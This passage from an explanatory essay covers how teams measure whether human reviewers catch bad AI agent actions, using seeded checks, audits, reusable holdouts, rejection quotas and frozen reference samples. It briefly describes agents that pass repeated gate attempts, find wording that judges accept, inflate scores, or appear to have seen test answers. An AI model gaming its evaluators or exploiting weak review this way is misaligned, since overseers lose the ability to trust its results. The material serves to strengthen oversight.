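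Planting more seeds would speed this up but could change the detection rate the team is measuring. People detect more targets when targets are common, so a rate measured with one seed in every ten requests may overstate detection in normal work. If the team keeps planting that many, the higher rate becomes the normal one, and the extra attention may be worth the interruptions.

The team should leave seeds out of the approval rate and the gate. Otherwise, under Dodge's plan, a reviewer who catches a seed would send the agent back to full review for a mistake it didn't make.

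Seeded checks also test employees, sometimes without their knowledge. Weber and Taneja say that anyone who records professionals at work to train an agent must first establish a lawful basis and the rights of the people observed. The same precaution seems right for seeds. I think it is fairest to tell reviewers that seeds exist and how the team will use the results, but not when the seeds will appear. Knowing this may make reviewers more careful, in which case the measured rate applies only while the program continues.

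Using the results to punish individual reviewers would be a mistake. Reviewers who fear a penalty have a reason to warn one another about the current seeds and to reject anything unusual, which raises the false-rejection rate. Reporting results only for the group avoids most of these problems, but it could hide one reviewer who approves everything.

### Estimating the bad-action share with audit samples

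An audit sample lets the team estimate q without working backwards from the rejection rate. The team chooses proposals at random, including those that went ahead without review, and somebody judges each one carefully. The share of bad proposals in the sample is the estimate.

An audit can give a more precise estimate than a much larger number of routine decisions. Suppose 22% of proposals are bad. Auditing 200 proposals estimates that share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad proposals, an estimate based on 1,000 of their routine decisions has a standard error of 4 points, even if the team knows the reviewers' error rates exactly.

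Factory standards also account for inspectors who miss defects. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2015) includes instructions for handling "ineffective screening", which is when a checking inspector finds a defect in something the first inspectors passed. A team could likewise audit approved proposals and restore full review when an auditor finds a serious mistake.

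An audit measures detection poorly when bad proposals are rare. In an example from Jarmak about testing automatic graders, a representative sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Seeding bad proposals avoids this problem because the team can choose how many to include.

Another option is to audit a larger share of the dangerous proposals and correct the overall estimate for this afterwards. Suppose an agent makes 980 requests to read files and 20 to delete database tables. An expert judges all 20 deletions and 100 randomly chosen reads, and finds that 6 deletions and 1 read are bad. The one bad read represents about 10 among all 980, so an estimated 16 of the 1,000 requests are bad, or 1.6%. Dividing 7 by 120 would give 5.8%, which is too high because deletions are overrepresented in the audit. The 30% rate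 for deletions is more useful for deciding whether the agent should delete tables without approval.

Comparing audit results with seed results can also reveal errors in either. If seeds suggest that reviewers catch half of bad proposals and an audit finds that 10% of proposals are bad, reviewers should be rejecting at least 5% of proposals. If they reject only 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the real bad proposals. The seeds were probably too easy to spot, or the auditor has a stricter standard than the reviewers.

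The auditor needs more time or better information than the original reviewer, and shouldn't see the original decision. An auditor who opens 200 proposals already marked "approved" may simply agree with most of them.

### Trying the same gate again and again

Even a well-designed gate becomes weaker if a team can keep trying to pass it. Acceptance sampling uses a sample to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The designer sets the consumer's risk, which is the probability that the test accepts a batch of unacceptable quality. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) points out that such a test only decides whether to accept the batch and isn't meant to estimate its error rate.

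Suppose a faulty version of an agent has a 5% chance of passing. If a team submits 20 faulty versions and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose the team also submits one good version, which has a 90% chance of passing. On average, one faulty version and 0.9 good ones will pass, so slightly more than half of the passes will be mistakes. A manager who sees only the passing version and the 5% error rate will be far too confident in that version.

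Some software retries automatically after a rejection. In *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a system for running teams of AI agents, language models judge each output, and another component redesigns the team after a rejection, up to five times before a person has to step in. If a faulty output had a 5% chance of passing, five independent faulty attempts would have a 23% chance of getting at least one through. The redesigns also use the judges' feedback, which can help the agents fix the fault or find wording that the judges accept. The system monitors for inflated scores and other signs of gaming, but this doesn't remove the need to count attempts.

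If the attempts are independent and the team knows how many there will be, it can make the test stricter. To keep the chance that at least one of 20 faulty versions passes near 5%, each version should have only a 0.25% chance of passing. A stricter test requires a larger sample or rejects more good versions.

This correction is not enough when developers learn from each result. They may fix the cases that failed, test again and repeat until the agent handles all of them. The twentieth version could then pass because it fits those cases, even if it does no better on new ones.

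### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a partial remedy in *The reusable holdout*. Developers work freely with one set of cases, the training set, and never see a second set, the holdout. When they want to know how well a version performs, they ask a program, which follows these steps:

1. It measures the version on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it reports only the training result.
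3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout result with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the developers need a new holdout.

For example, suppose the threshold is about 2 percentage points. If a version handles 94% of the training cases and 93.5% of the holdout cases correctly, the developers see 94% and learn only that the two figures are close. If a later version scores 99% and 93%, they might see 93.4%. They can then tell that the improvement was mostly an artifact of the training cases, but the noise makes it hard to work out which holdout cases the version got wrong.

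The method builds on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for limiting what anyone can learn about a single record from a published result. Here it limits what the developers learn about individual holdout cases. In a simulation by Dwork and colleagues, the labels were random, so nothing could predict them better than chance. An analyst who reused an ordinary holdout still seemed to find a useful predictor, while one who used the new method correctly found none.

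The guarantee holds only if both sets come from the same population, so it doesn't protect a team whose agent has moved on to different work. It also can't correct mistakes reviewers made when they labelled both sets. Because of the noise, the holdout has to be fairly large, which is difficult for rare, dangerous actions.

New versions of an agent also make different proposals for the same request, so human judges have to do new work for each evaluation. The reusable holdout is therefore easiest to use when a program can check the result, for example by testing whether a rollback restored the service.

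A simpler remedy is to replace the test cases regularly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that independent assessors compare agents from different institutions on hidden scenarios that change over time. The assessors would record which set of scenarios they used, so that nobody judges an agent to be better because its set was easier. The draft also recommends investigating unusual successes. An agent that suddenly handles every scenario may have seen the answers rather than improved.

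### Signs that reviewers are paying attention

Approval logs contain more easily collected evidence of attention, such as decision times, edits and rejections. The financial-services draft uses this evidence to classify agents. In its tier T2, a person approves every important action. If the log shows that people accept proposals reflexively, the draft places the agent in tier T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or encounters a defined hazard.

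The draft sensibly gives no cutoff for reflexive acceptance, because two seconds may be enough to review a request to open a public web page but not a request to change a customer's loan. For T3 agents, the draft covers different measures, including how long people take to notice a request for help and to take competent control.

Official rules in Europe focus on whether human reviewers can exercise real judgement. The European Union's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* objects that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, and that it leaves the reliability of deployed agents unmeasured.

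The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high approval rate alone doesn't fail this test, since the system may usually be right. Seeded checks would be much better evidence of genuine assessment than a log of approvals.

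### What a rejection quota does

A manager who worries about reflexive approval might require reviewers to reject at least 5% of proposals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad, and reviewers catch half of the bad ones. They have 10 rejections and need 50, so they also reject 40 good proposals, which brings the approval rate to 95%.

The agent then gets worse and makes 40 bad proposals. Reviewers catch 20 of them and need to reject only 30 good ones to fill the quota. The approval rate is still 95%, even though the number of bad proposals that get through has doubled from 10 to 20. Because of the quota, the approval rate no longer reflects the quality of the proposals, and the team is also rejecting good work. A reviewer could meet the quota by rejecting every twentieth proposal without reading any.

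The same thing can happen with the other measures. If the team requires at least ten seconds per decision, reviewers can click after ten seconds while reading something else. If it rewards edits, they can change a few words in a correct proposal.

These measures work better as reasons to look closer. If a reviewer's median decision time falls from 30 seconds to three, the team can include more of that reviewer's recent approvals in the next audit. The reviewer may have become careless or may be getting simpler requests. The team can use the audit to tell which, without setting a rule for how long each decision should take.

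### Freezing a reference sample

A change in the approval rate can come from the agent, the reviewers or the standard they apply. Weber and Taneja distinguish similar causes of a fall in an agent's quality scores, because each needs a different response. If the professional's methods have changed, the system should observe the new ones. If the agent has got worse, the team should restore an earlier version and review more often. If the scoring criteria have changed, the team should revise them and recalculate the old scores.

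A frozen reference sample helps a team tell whether a change in approval rates comes from the proposals or from the reviewing. The team keeps a fixed set of proposals, each with a careful judgement and everything the reviewer would have seen, and gives the set to reviewers again at intervals. Since the proposals stay the same, a change in the results must come from the reviewers or their working conditions.

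Suppose the sample contains 100 bad proposals and 100 good ones. In January, reviewers reject 60 of the bad ones and 2 of the good ones. In June, they reject 20 of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Over the same period, the approval rate for real proposals rises from 94% to 98%. The team would have good reason to attribute the rise to weaker reviewing. If the sample results had stayed the same, a better agent or easier requests would be a more likely explanation.

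The frozen proposals should appear among real ones, with the same protection against taking effect as other seeds. This keeps the results comparable with everyday review, because reviewers who receive all 200 in one sitting know they are taking a test. Reviewers may also remember proposals from the last round, so each should see only part of the sample each time.

Developers shouldn't train on the sample or use it to choose between versions of the agent. If its contents are confidential, the team can publish a cryptographic commitment (a short code calculated from the files) so that any later change is detectable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests this for confidential test inputs in general.

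The right answers can change even when the proposals stay fixed. A rollback that was correct in January may be wrong in June because the company has replaced its servers. An expert should therefore recheck the answers occasionally and keep the old judgements, so the team can see whether the standard has changed.

The sample also can't include new kinds of mistakes the agent makes after an update. The team can add recent cases as a separate set and use both sets for a while before retiring the old one. If reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes in the old set and 40% in the new one in the same month, the new set is harder. Without the overlap, the lower rate after the switch would look like a drop in reviewers' attention.

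How often to remeasure depends on how quickly conditions change. A new model, a redesigned approval prompt or several new reviewers would each justify an immediate check. Small samples can reliably detect only large changes. With 100 bad proposals in each check, a fall in detection from 60% to 20% would be unmistakable, but a fall to 50% could easily be due to chance. If the results are independent, the team would need roughly 400 bad proposals in each check to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall.
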